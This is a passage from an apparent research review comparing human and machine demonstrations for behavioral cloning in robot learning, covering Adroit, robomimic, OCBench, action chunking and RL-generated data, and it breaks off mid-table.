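Rajeswaran and colleagues recorded 25 successful human demonstrations per task in virtual reality, using a headset and a sensor glove that controlled the simulated hand. They added a little random noise to the joint commands to counter distribution shift, an idea close to DART's. The "expert" dataset has 5,000 trajectories per task from a policy improved by RL, according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Fu and colleagues added a third dataset, "cloned", by training an imitation policy on the demonstrations, running it, and mixing the resulting data with the demonstrations in equal parts.

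Their sizes and BC scores are as follows, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| | Pen | Hammer | Door | Relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions, human | 5,000 | 11,310 | 6,729 | 9,942 |
| Transitions, cloned | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Transitions, expert | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| BC score, human | 34.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
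| BC score, cloned | 56.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| BC score, expert | 85.1 | 125.6 | 34.9 | 101.3 |

BC fails almost completely on three of the four human datasets. Rajeswaran and colleagues had seen similar failures when they cloned the demonstrations. Their hammer policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

Some of these scores depend on how the researchers trained BC. For *CORL*, a library of offline RL code, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) trained it for a million gradient steps, compared with Fu and colleagues' 500,000. They got 105.4 instead of 34.9 on the door expert data and 71.0 instead of 34.4 on the pen human data. The other three human scores stayed at about 3 or below. The gap between the datasets therefore remains, but it is wider on the door and narrower on the pen than in the original scores.

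### What a score of 100 stands for

Fu and colleagues compute the score from the return, which is the total reward in one attempt, averaged over many attempts:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{policy's return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert's return}-\text{random return}}.$$

On the door task, random actions earn a return of about −56 and the expert about 2,880. BC trained on the expert data earned 969, and $100 \times (969+56)/(2{,}880+56)$ gives the 34.9 in the table. The score measures return, not success rate, and can exceed 100.

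The expert policy whose performance is scored as 100 began as a clone of the human demonstrations and was then improved with RL. When Rajeswaran and colleagues tried RL without demonstrations and rewarded only completed tasks, the policy learned nothing on hammer, door and relocate, because random exploration never succeeded. Starting from the demonstrations, their relocation policy reached 90% success after about 10,000 attempts (52 rounds of 200). Despite its separate label, the expert data therefore combines what people demonstrated with what a policy learned from thousands of its own attempts, and a learner that clones the expert benefits from both.

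Starting from human demonstrations may also affect generalisation. Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the mass and size of the object in the relocation task and found that policies that started from demonstrations performed better than policies trained by RL alone. They suggest that the human strategies are more robust. This is plausible, but the policies trained by RL alone also learned from a different, hand-shaped reward, so the demonstrations may not be the only cause.

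### Six differences at once

The human and expert datasets differ in at least six respects:

- Number of trajectories. There are 25 in one and 5,000 in the other. Since every attempt starts from a new random scene, the expert data also covers far more scenes.
- Number of transitions. The expert data has between 88 and 149 times as many, depending on the task.
- Source. The labels distinguish a person from an RL policy.
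- Consistency. The human trajectories are non-Markovian and vary from person to person, as *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.
- Episode length. Human attempts at the door average 269 steps and those at the hammer 452, while the expert's last 200.
- Reward used for scoring. The reward favours speed, and people were slow.

Episode length and reward can keep the human scores low even when the imitation is good. According to Kumar and colleagues, a step at which the door is fully open earns at least 9 points, and any other step earns less. In a 200-step episode, a policy that opens the door at step 60 collects those points for 140 steps, while one that opens it at step 195 collects them for only 5.

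*MoDem* (2022), which combined a few demonstrations with reinforcement learning, limited episodes to 200 steps for the door task and 250 for the hammer task. Fewer than 5 of the human demonstrations met the strict success criterion within those limits, so a policy that copied the demonstrators perfectly, including their pace, would fail most of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) lists the demonstrations' average score as 28 on the door and 24 on the hammer, even though Rajeswaran and colleagues gathered only successful attempts. BC's 0.5 on the door should therefore be compared with 28 at most, not 100. BC still fails, but scoring explains part of the gap between the human and expert datasets. It explains less on relocate, where the demonstrations average 87 and BC scores zero. Even there, a typical demonstration takes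 398 steps, so a test that stops at 200 would lower the score a perfect imitator could reach.

Kumar and colleagues worked around these problems in their own Adroit experiments. They tested on versions of the tasks with longer episodes and trained offline RL on a simpler reward of 1 for each step at the goal and 0 for every other step.

### The pen demonstrations probably came from a machine

Pen is the only task where BC learns something useful from the 25 trajectories, but those trajectories probably didn't come from a human, despite their "human" label. Rajeswaran and colleagues explain that the task was hard to demonstrate in virtual reality because the system gave no sense of touch, so they used a policy trained by RL on a carefully shaped reward as the demonstrator.

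Fu and colleagues took their demonstrations from that project and list the pen data as human, but the data look as if a program generated them. The 25 trajectories contain exactly 5,000 transitions, or 200 each if they are equally long. They score 203 on average, about twice the 107 of the pen expert data, but the expert episodes are half as long, so the two datasets score about the same per step.

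If the label is wrong, both pen datasets come from RL policies, one with 25 trajectories and the other with 5,000. The larger set raised BC's score from 34 to 85 in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and from 71 to 110 in Tarasov and colleagues'. These gains would then be reasonable evidence that more data helps when the kind of source is the same, although the two policies may differ in other ways.

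BC failed on all three datasets recorded from people and on no others. The human data may not be the cause, because pen, the remaining task, may simply be easier. It was the only task that RL could learn from completion rewards alone. Fu and colleagues also trained an ordinary RL method in the simulator, and it scored 21.6 on pen and about zero on the other three tasks.

### A million transitions with little new in them

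The cloned datasets are as large as the expert ones, so they help separate the effect of the number of transitions from the effect of what the transitions contain. BC trained on them scored about zero on hammer, door and relocate, no better than with the original 25 demonstrations. Tarasov and colleagues found the same. On pen, the cloned data raised BC's score from 34.4 to 56.9 in one of the two experiments but lowered it from 71.0 to 51.9 in the other.

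The way Fu and colleagues built these datasets explains the failures. Half of each consists of copies of the same 25 demonstrations. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) says that there are 100 copies of each, alongside 2,500 trajectories from the clone, which would make 5,000 trajectories. The actual counts are lower. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists between 3,605 and 4,357 for three of the tasks. For relocate, Farama Foundation's *Cloned*, a page from the organisation that now hosts the data, gives 3,758 episodes. That figure fits a mixture balanced by transitions instead of trajectories:

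- If the clone's 2,500 trajectories last 200 steps each, they fill 500,000 transitions.
- Human trajectories of 398 steps fill the other 500,000 with about 1,257 copies, or 50 of each demonstration.
- The total is 3,757 trajectories.

Half of the million transitions would then be about 10,000 human transitions, each repeated 50 times. The BC objective is an average over the data, so repeating every transition equally often doesn't change it.

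The other half comes from a policy that mostly fails. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that Fu and colleagues mixed in demonstrations for this reason. In the relocate data, human trajectories make up a third of the mixture and average 87, which contributes 29 points. The whole dataset averages 29.0, so the clone's trajectories must have scored close to zero.

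Those trajectories contain new states that an imitator drifts into, but the actions recorded there are the clone's own mistakes, not the expert corrections that DAgger would add. The cloned data is therefore strong evidence that a high transition count doesn't help BC by itself, although it isn't a pure test of volume because half of the data is also bad.

Farama Foundation's *Door* describes the clone as an imitation policy trained on both the expert and human demonstrations, while Fu and colleagues mention only the human demonstrations. A policy trained on the expert data would probably have succeeded more often, so the near-zero scores fit Fu and colleagues' account better.

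### The missing control

A simple way to separate the effects of source and amount would be to train BC on 25 of the 5,000 expert trajectories and compare the result with BC trained on the 25 human ones. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for all four tasks. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) cut the expert data to 10 trajectories per task, but its learners also trained on human or cloned data as examples of imperfect behaviour. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) describes mixing 30 or 200 unlabelled expert trajectories into the human and cloned data, so its learner also has both sources. Orsini and colleagues came closer, with an 11-trajectory comparison of human and machine demonstrators.

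Even the simple experiment would need some care. Twenty-five expert trajectories for the hammer task contain 5,000 transitions, while the human data contain 11,310, so using the same number of trajectories would not give the same number of transitions. The test would also have to allow enough time for a policy that works at a human pace, and count successes instead of adding up rewards.

Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AdaDemo*, varied the amount of data on Adroit, using a single policy that learned several tasks from images by BC. When they collected more demonstrations evenly across the tasks, success reached 62% and then rose only slightly, even with far more data. They did better with a third as many demonstrations by concentrating on the tasks and starting states where the current policy failed. This suggests that the plateau was partly due to which tasks and states the demonstrations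 covered. Their method accepts demonstrations from planners, RL policies or people, but they didn't compare these sources.

### Later scores on the human data

In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to rate how well any proposed action fits the current state, rather than to output an action directly. The policy then searches for the action with the highest rating. Such a policy can switch abruptly between actions, or choose one of several good ones, without averaging them. Like ordinary BC, it uses no rewards.

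Most later work on these datasets uses rewards. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents ReBRAC, an offline RL method that trains a policy to increase the return while staying close to the recorded actions. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) updates it with a more expressive policy and a search over sampled actions at test time. The table compares these results with Tarasov and colleagues' plain BC, and includes Florence and colleagues' raw returns converted to the 0–100 scale.

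| Human dataset | Demonstrations' own average | Plain BC | Implicit BC | ReBRAC | ReBRAC-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses rewards | | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pen | 203 | 71.0 | 83.5 | 103.5 | 114.9 |
| Hammer | 24 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Door | 28 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relocate | 87 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The clearest progress is on pen, where the demonstrator was probably a machine. Florence and colleagues' own version of plain BC scored about 69 there, so the implicit policy added only about 15 points. A nearest-neighbour baseline, which looks up similar recorded states instead of training a policy network, scored about 61, so the pen test evidently doesn't require much generalisation. By contrast, the same kind of baseline succeeded at most 4% of the time on Florence and colleagues' block-pushing tasks.

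On the door task, implicit BC's score of 14 is half of what the demonstrations earned, so it is better than it looks. S4RL, an offline RL method that Florence and colleagues included for comparison, scores higher, at about 27. Newer methods have not improved on this. *AdamO* (2026) tests a new optimiser with several offline RL methods, and its best scores on the human data are 4.8 on the door, 3.1 on the hammer and 0.7 on relocate.

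These failures are easy to miss in an average over all the Adroit datasets, because the high scores on the expert datasets dominate it. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore also gives an average without the expert datasets.

ReBRAC-v2 scored 24.0 on the door task with the cloned data and 0.0 with the human data alone. This fits Kumar and colleagues' argument that noisy data becomes more useful when it comes with rewards. But this is a single result, and Tarasov and Katzschmann tuned two coefficients over a grid of 16 settings.

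### Tests in the training environment

All of these scores come from the simulated environments that produced the data, with new random positions from the usual range. BC's score of 101 on relocate with the expert data therefore shows that it handles new ball and target positions from the range it trained on. Fu and colleagues' Adroit tests don't include new objects or changed physics.

A slightly wider range of starting positions can lower a policy's success rate considerably. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) describes a relocation policy trained on Rajeswaran and colleagues' demonstrations and then improved with 100 rounds of RL. The training attempts started within a region 0.3 m wide. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time in that region, but only 69% when the region was widened to 0.5 m. If the starting positions were spread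 evenly across the 0.5 m width, three-fifths of them fell inside the original region, so the success rate outside it was about 30% at most.

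## Controlled comparisons of human and machine demonstrators

The human and expert datasets in Adroit differ in size, episode length and source. Other experiments hold more of these factors fixed, but their results conflict on whether human or machine demonstrators are better. Much of this conflict arises because "machine data" can come from a converged expert, a half-trained policy or a script.

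### Eleven trajectories from either source

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with adversarial imitation, where the learner practises in the simulator and a discriminator's output serves as its reward. Their program had more than 50 adjustable choices, such as the RL algorithm and the size of the discriminator. They drew the settings at random, so they could see whether a choice helped across many combinations rather than only in one tuned by hand.

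Orsini and colleagues used ten tasks. Six had demonstrations only from RL experts: five simulated walking and running robots, and Adroit's pen. The other four were Adroit's door and hammer, each with expert and with human data. Every task had 11 trajectories, which removes the 200-fold difference in trajectory count between the full expert and human Adroit datasets. The human trajectories are still longer, especially on the hammer. To make the tasks harder, they also kept only every twentieth state–action pair, so 11 expert trajectories of 200 steps leave about 110 pairs.

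For each option, they report the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. The best options depended on the demonstrator. In the table, $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator.

| Choice | RL-expert demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
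| Reward for the learner | $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
| Discriminator's input | states and actions, on most tasks | states alone |
| Regularisation | matters mainly on harder tasks; spectral normalisation among the best | helps more; a loss called PUGAIL is best |
| Discriminator's size and learning rate | less sensitive | smaller and slower is better |

Regularisation here means anything that stops the discriminator from memorising the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to quirks in human demonstrations than to those in demonstrations from an RL policy.

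They also report being the first to solve these tasks by imitation from the human datasets. BC scored about zero on the door and hammer tasks with all 25 human trajectories, but 11 of them evidently contain enough information for a learner that can practise. BC's failure on Adroit therefore doesn't show that the human data were useless or too few for every method.

### Why the best reward might depend on the demonstrator

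The two reward formulas treat unfamiliar behaviour very differently. Let $E$ be how often the demonstrator produces a given state–action pair, and $\pi$ how often the learner does. A perfect discriminator outputs $D=E/(E+\pi)$, and substituting this gives

$$-\ln(1-D)=\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{E}{\pi}\Big),\qquad \ln D-\ln(1-D)=\ln\frac{E}{\pi}.$$

When the demonstrator never produces a pair, $E=0$, so the formula on the left gives a reward of zero and the one on the right gives minus infinity.

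The average of $\ln(E/\pi)$ over the learner's own behaviour is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,E)$, so maximising this reward minimises a divergence that has no upper limit. The other reward corresponds to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(E\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\pi+E),$$

which treats the learner and the demonstrator symmetrically and never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Suppose the learner spends 20% of its time in states where the demonstrator never went and matches the demonstrator's distribution for the rest. The first divergence is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.07.

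The learner cannot match the human demonstrations exactly, because the people had no time limit and could end an attempt whenever they thought the task was done, while the learner must act for exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded penalty works better when some mismatch is unavoidable. They give a similar explanation for the discriminator's inputs. A learner that has to move at a different speed from the person needs different commands to pass through the same states, so comparing actions penalises it for a difference it can't avoid.

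The formula $-\ln(1-D)$ is never negative, so it rewards a learner simply for keeping an episode going. This accounted for much of its advantage on tasks where a fall ends the episode. It doesn't explain the formula's success on the door and hammer tasks, because their episodes have a fixed length.

If the mismatch explanation is right, part of the effect comes from how Rajeswaran and colleagues recorded the human demonstrations, and an RL expert with no time limit might produce the same effect. Some of the hammer demonstrations also have low returns and may be failures. Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from two environments, but their results are still good evidence that a ranking of imitation methods on RL-generated data may not hold on human data. This is a problem for the many methods tested only on RL data.

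### When the human data won

The result in Mandlekar and colleagues' benchmark, robomimic, was the opposite of Adroit's. BC did better with human data than with machine data on the two tasks that had both, lifting a cube and moving a drinks can into a bin. The table gives success rates in per cent. BCQ (Batch-Constrained Q-learning) is an offline RL method that estimates the value of actions but considers only those similar to the recorded ones.

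| Dataset | BC | BC with a recurrent network | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 |
| Lift, one experienced operator | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| Can, one experienced operator | 95.3 | 100 | 88.7 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100 | 62.7 |
| Can, paired human successes and failures | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 |

The machine data includes attempts by half-trained copies of the RL policy, so this is not a comparison of a human expert with a machine expert. The human data gave better results even though the experienced operator's dataset has only 200 demonstrations and each copy contributed 300 attempts. The main reason is probably the quality of the demonstrators.

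BCQ beats BC only on the machine data. A natural explanation, from Kumar and colleagues' theory, is that rewards let a learner separate good behaviour from bad, but the last row of the table doesn't fit it. For that dataset, people recorded a success and a failure from each starting position, so the rewards should have been just as informative, yet BCQ still did worse than BC.

The human data may have lacked coverage. Hundreds of attempts from each of many different policies show the results of many different actions in similar states, while a pair of human attempts shows only two. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess. Machine data does not suit every offline RL method, either. CQL, another such method, succeeded 1.3% of the time on the machine version of the can task.

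The table also allows a direct test of whether memory helps more with human data, as it should if people are less Markovian than RL policies. On the can task, the recurrent network added 4 points with machine data, about 5 with data from one experienced operator and 14 with data from six operators. The scores with human data reached 100%, so the true benefit may be larger, but the measured gain with one operator was close to the gain with machine data.

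### Imitating a person with a script

Human demonstrations are expensive, and researchers cannot remove a person's habits one at a time to see which ones matter. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) therefore wrote scripts that imitate those habits. Their benchmark, OCBench, has 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm and can generate up to 200,000 steps per second on one graphics processor.

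They designed the scripts around three properties that they think human demonstrations have:

- The trajectories are narrow. They follow smooth paths without the random jitter that earlier scripts added at every step.
- Each action depends strongly on what came before, because the demonstrator is carrying out a plan.
- The strategies vary. The same object may be grasped from different sides, or the steps of a task done in a different order.

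To produce such data, a script picks random waypoints for each phase of the task and joins them with smooth curves. It also varies the speed and the grasping angle, and occasionally makes a mistake and recovers from it.

Park and Levine examined older data from scripts and RL policies, in which many actions are at the limits of the allowed range, −1 or +1, or spread almost evenly across it. Neither pattern appears in the human dataset they used for comparison. The three properties are hypotheses about people, though, and a similar distribution of actions doesn't confirm them.

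These scripts produce many different paths but little data close to each one. Simchowitz and colleagues' theory predicts that this combination will cause problems, because smooth curves, unlike jittery ones, contain few examples of correction near the path.

On OCBench, policies that choose one action at a time do far worse than policies that use action chunking, and networks have to be large. Park and Levine found both effects much weaker on a comparable pick-and-place task from an older scripted benchmark, OGBench, and on robomimic's machine data. The recording rate could account for some of what looks like an effect of human-like behaviour. OCBench runs at 50 steps per second with seven joint commands, while OGBench runs at 20 with five commands. A lighter version of OCBench, with 10 steps per second, faster movements and simpler scripts, needs much smaller networks.

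### Chunks, delays and memory

Park and Levine's most useful experiments use streaming data, in which the script keeps replacing old episodes with new ones during training, so a shortage of data can't explain a failure. On two tasks, moving a block and moving a disk between pegs, policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while those that chose 25 actions at once (half a second of movement) did well.

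One explanation is that chunking leaves fewer decisions in which to make errors. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati and colleagues tested this on human data with "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so delay should not help if chunking works only by reducing the number of decisions.

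It helped considerably. The table gives success rates in per cent with the best chunk length or delay. LIBERO-90 has 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and the other rows use the experienced operator's data from robomimic.

| Human dataset | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
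| Square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |
| Handing over a hammer | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |

An old observation can be useful because people don't act on the current state alone. On LIBERO-90, Lazzati and colleagues found that the observation from 10 steps earlier, about half a second, predicted the person's action better than the current one did. If the person's action depended only on the current observation, an older one could not carry more information about it. (The policies saw camera images, so an object that has since disappeared behind the gripper could contribute as well.)

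One of their examples, a robot arm opening a drawer, shows that the latch problem described earlier also occurs in real human data. The demonstrators pause when the gripper reaches the handle, perhaps to check the grip, and then pull. At that point, error rises sharply for a policy that sees only the current image, but not for a delayed policy.

Yet non-Markovian behaviour explains only part of the benefit. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how non-Markovian the demonstrators were and how much chunking helped. They argue that older observations are also more reliable, because the learner had had less time by then to drift from the demonstrations.

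They attribute most of the rest to what they call implicit ensembling. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different delays, and executing a chunk uses these predictions in turn. Choosing a random delay at each step also uses these predictions. In the table, this brings the success rate close to that of chunking, even on the tool task, where a fixed delay does much worse. Combining several separately trained chunking policies raised success on the hammer task from 12.6% to 41.5% without more demonstrations. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each, random delays again matched or beat chunking.

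Because their demonstrator was a script, Park and Levine could change it directly. They made a version that draws a new plan at every step, which removes the dependence on the past but keeps the task the same. The gap between single actions and chunks narrowed but did not disappear. This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of non-Markovian behaviour, and its result is consistent with the finding of Lazzati and colleagues that both this behaviour and compounding errors matter.

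The two studies differ slightly on delays, and the recording rate is a likely reason. In Park and Levine's test, random delays did well but not as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues worked mostly at 15 to 20 steps per second, and they report that delays no longer matched chunking at 50 to 60. They suggest that people adjust their movements by sight only 2 to 10 times a second, so several consecutive actions at the higher rate belong to one human decision. If so, a recording at 50 steps per second is more strongly non-Markovian than one of the same person at 10.

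Park and Levine tried a seemingly more direct remedy, giving the policy a memory by adding the previous 24 states to its input. These policies had lower loss and lower error in their predicted actions but did worse at the task. Overfitting can't be the cause, because they were trained on streaming data. A policy with a memory may learn to repeat its last action, which is usually a good prediction in smooth data but doesn't work when the movement has to change. Alternatively, a longer input may be more likely to contain something unfamiliar. Mandlekar and colleagues, however, found that memory usually helped on their human datasets. The experiments differ in recording rate, network and amount of data, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

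### A deterministic copy of the demonstrators

People may also be hard to imitate because their behaviour is multimodal, meaning they act in distinctly different ways in the same situation. Many researchers have credited the success of generative policies to their ability to handle this. A generative policy learns a distribution of actions and samples from it, while a regression policy is trained to minimise squared error and outputs a single action. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression policies with flow policies, a kind of generative policy, on 28 benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the two performed about equally on most tasks, and flow policies were clearly better only on some tasks that need high precision.

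On robomimic's tool-hanging task, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrator with a flow policy trained on the human data. They ran the policy with its randomness switched off and recorded a new dataset in which the same state always leads to the same action.

| Demonstrator | Flow policy | Regression policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 58% |
| Deterministic copy | 72% | 64% |

The machine data helped the regression policy and hurt the flow policy, so the better source depends on the learner. The gap between the two policies narrowed from 20 points to 8. Human variability may therefore explain some of the original gap, but not all of it, because a gap remains without that variability. The flow policy may have done worse on machine data because the machine demonstrator is slightly worse than the person it imitates.

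Pan and colleagues also looked for multimodal behaviour in the trained flow policies and found little. At moments where several actions seemed equally good, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. Replacing a single sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success on the tool task only from 80% to 76%. Averaging should have lowered success far more if the policy had been choosing between distinct actions, such as going left or right.

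They suggest that the amount of data explains this. A few hundred demonstrations are so sparse in a high-dimensional state space that two conflicting actions rarely occur in nearly the same state, so a network can fit both by switching abruptly from one to the other as the state changes. Failures like driving the fingertips into the end of a door handle may therefore be rarer in practice than they sound, at least for small datasets on a single task. The problem could return with larger datasets, which would contain more near-identical states.

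### Network size and the scale of the inputs

Networks for D4RL's simulated tasks typically have about half a million parameters. On OCBench, Park and Levine found that success kept rising with network size up to about half a billion parameters, even though the tasks were basic and the policies received exact object positions instead of images. These were flow policies, which are harder to train than some alternatives, so Park and Levine repeated the test with a policy that predicts actions as a sequence of tokens. Small networks did better with tokens than with flow, but larger networks still outperformed them.

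The claim that human data needs larger networks than machine data rests mainly on the scripts of OCBench, where the recording rate also differs. Pan and colleagues are also cited as evidence, but their comparison of network sizes used two tasks with human demonstrations and no machine data. It found that regression was relatively strong in small networks and that flow policies gained more from additional capacity.

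Park and Levine also tested generalisation more directly by multiplying the position coordinates in the input by 10 or by 0.1, which changes no information. With unlimited data, training and validation errors were almost identical in every case, but success rates differed substantially. They then compared each policy's actions with those the script would have taken in the states the policy reached while acting. Disagreement in those states tracked success better than validation error did. This comparison needs a demonstrator that can supply an action for any state, so it is possible with a script but not with a file of human recordings alone.

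Even unlimited demonstrations do not constrain how a policy behaves in states the demonstrator never visits. Here, the scale of the inputs determined that behaviour, and more data from the same source would not have shown which scale was better.

### More data, slightly worse results

Park and Levine also found two tasks where a larger dataset produced a worse policy, by a small but statistically significant margin. In one, the robot moves a block to a fixed place, and they compared 10,000 episodes with 50,000. In the other, it puts a block in a drawer and operates a window and several locks, and they compared 10,000 episodes with 30,000. The same script generated all the data, and they averaged the results over four independently drawn datasets of each size.

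Researchers had reported similar reversals in driving and robotics, and suspected that the additional data was biased or came from a different distribution. That can't be the reason here, because this experiment kept the source and distribution fixed and varied only the amount of data, which is rare.

Park and Levine tested two explanations and rejected both as sufficient:

- The training loss may be a poor measure of performance. The squared error of the predicted actions tracks success better than the loss does, but it doesn't account for the reversal either.
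- The network may be too small for the larger dataset. The reversal persisted in networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters.

The remaining explanation is that overfitting can be useful. A policy that has nearly memorised its data tends to find the most similar demonstration and follow it closely, which keeps it near recorded states and limits compounding errors. A policy trained on more data may not follow any single demonstration as closely. Consistent with this, success in a related experiment held steady or kept rising long after the validation loss began to worsen.

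Still, the evidence is indirect, and the test with larger networks does not quite fit it. A larger network should memorise 50,000 episodes more easily, so one might have expected the reversal to shrink. Park and Levine treat the question as open.

The finding also gives little support for collecting only a few human demonstrations, because even the smaller datasets had 10,000 episodes, or about 7 million transitions for the block task. A policy trained on that much data may gain little from new episodes, whereas one trained on 25 demonstrations usually gains a lot.

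### When the RL expert won

The strongest case for machine demonstrators comes from experiments on real robots. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) started with two generalist robot models, OpenVLA and Octo. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. Its developers had already trained it on 970,000 robot episodes. For each new task, Xu and colleagues trained a separate RL policy on the robot until it succeeded consistently, then fine-tuned the generalist on recordings of that policy, using ordinary BC. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of successful human demonstrations.

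The RL data gave higher success rates than the human data on every task, which included plugging in connectors, fitting a part into a board and placing objects in a bowl. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as OpenVLA's 19 successes out of 20 against 16 on the bowl task, but others are large. On a task that combined grasping and inserting a part, OpenVLA succeeded 20 times out of 20 when RL supplied the insertion data and people supplied the rest, compared with 12 out of 20 when people supplied all the data.

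Xu and colleagues also varied the amount of data. On a VGA connector, OpenVLA reached 100% with 45 RL episodes but needed 300 human ones. On a USB-C connector that was not in the training data, it reached 100% with 150 RL episodes but stayed at 90% with 900 human ones. For this kind of task, six times as much human data did not make up for the difference in source.

This result is compatible with the robomimic result because the two studies used different kinds of machine data. Mandlekar and colleagues' machine data came from good and bad copies of a policy, whereas Xu and colleagues recorded only policies that had finished training and kept the number of successful episodes equal. Data from a machine demonstrator can be better than a person's when the machine is an expert.

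To find out why, Xu and colleagues took the human demonstrations of the part-fitting task and replaced each recorded action with the one the RL policy would have taken in the same state. This raised success by more than 50% with 25, 50 or 75 trajectories, and closed most of the gap with training on RL data alone. The actions mattered most, although the states the RL policy visited also helped. Near the hole, human actions clustered around zero with a slight drift in the right direction, while the RL policy's actions were large and nearly always pointed towards the hole.

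Park and Levine consider actions near the limit of the range to be unlike human data. Here these actions were an advantage, since a learner can pick out a large, consistent movement more easily than a slight one.

But the relabelling experiment does not separate two explanations. The RL actions may be better in themselves, as Xu and colleagues conclude. They may also be easier to predict from what the robot sees. The RL policy chose its actions from the robot's wrist camera and its position and force readings, and the generalist received images from the same camera. A person watches from another viewpoint and remembers what happened a moment ago, which breaks a condition of Foster and colleagues' guarantee for BC. Replacing human actions with RL actions could therefore improve both the quality of the actions and their predictability. Adding a third demonstrator, a person who could see only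 the wrist camera's image, would help separate the two effects.

The count of 45 RL episodes also understates the experience needed to produce the machine's data, because it excludes all the attempts the policy made while learning. People intervened during that training to correct the policy, so some human skill went into the data, as with the Adroit expert.

Even a good RL policy is not always the best demonstrator for a less precise learner, because it may rely on precision the learner lacks. The RL policies learned to finish quickly, so on the bowl task they released the object as soon as it had cleared the rim. The generalist copied this with slightly worse timing, and sometimes it dropped the object too early and it bounced out. A slower human release would leave more room for error.

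The ability to handle new scenes did not come from the RL expert either. When the bowl task had a new object and background, the RL policy's successes fell from 20 out of 20 to 1. OpenVLA, fine-tuned on that policy's data, succeeded 10 times, presumably because of its earlier training on a wide range of robot data. It kept some of the precision that the RL policy had only within a narrow range of scenes.

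### Later work with RL-generated data

Later studies have mostly supported Xu and colleagues. *Beyond Human Demonstrations* (2025) used RL to train a diffusion policy, another kind of generative policy, and recorded its trajectories as training data for vision-language-action models. Models trained on this data did better than those trained on human demonstrations, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The paper attributes this to the low variance of the trajectories, which fits Belkhale and colleagues' argument for consistent actions.

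*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses RL to learn a correction to an existing policy's actions instead of a new policy. In the real-robot test, a generalist model trained on picking up a blue cube from a clear table and on inserting a peg, then had to pick up blue and red cubes among clutter. It generalised better after fine-tuning on the RL data than on human teleoperation data. *RDGen* (2026) also generates demonstrations with RL to train vision-language-action models, and *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) distils specialist RL policies into them.

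These methods automate the robot's actions more fully than the choice of situations in which it collects data. In the residual RL study's peg task, the RL policy supplied the actions, but people had to provide the range of hole positions by repeatedly moving the hole during data collection.

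## What extra demonstrations are worth

A team with a few dozen human demonstrations can record more, find better operators, or use software to adapt the demonstrations it already has. Each of these usually improves the policy, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on whether the added data covers new situations, contains more consistent actions, or only repeats what the dataset already contains.

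### Recording more

Mandlekar and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size in robomimic by training the recurrent version of BC on random subsets of their human data. For each task, the experienced operator had recorded 200 demonstrations and the six operators of mixed skill had recorded 300 in total. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that received exact object positions as input.

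| | One operator, 40 | 100 | 200 | Six operators, 60 | 150 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
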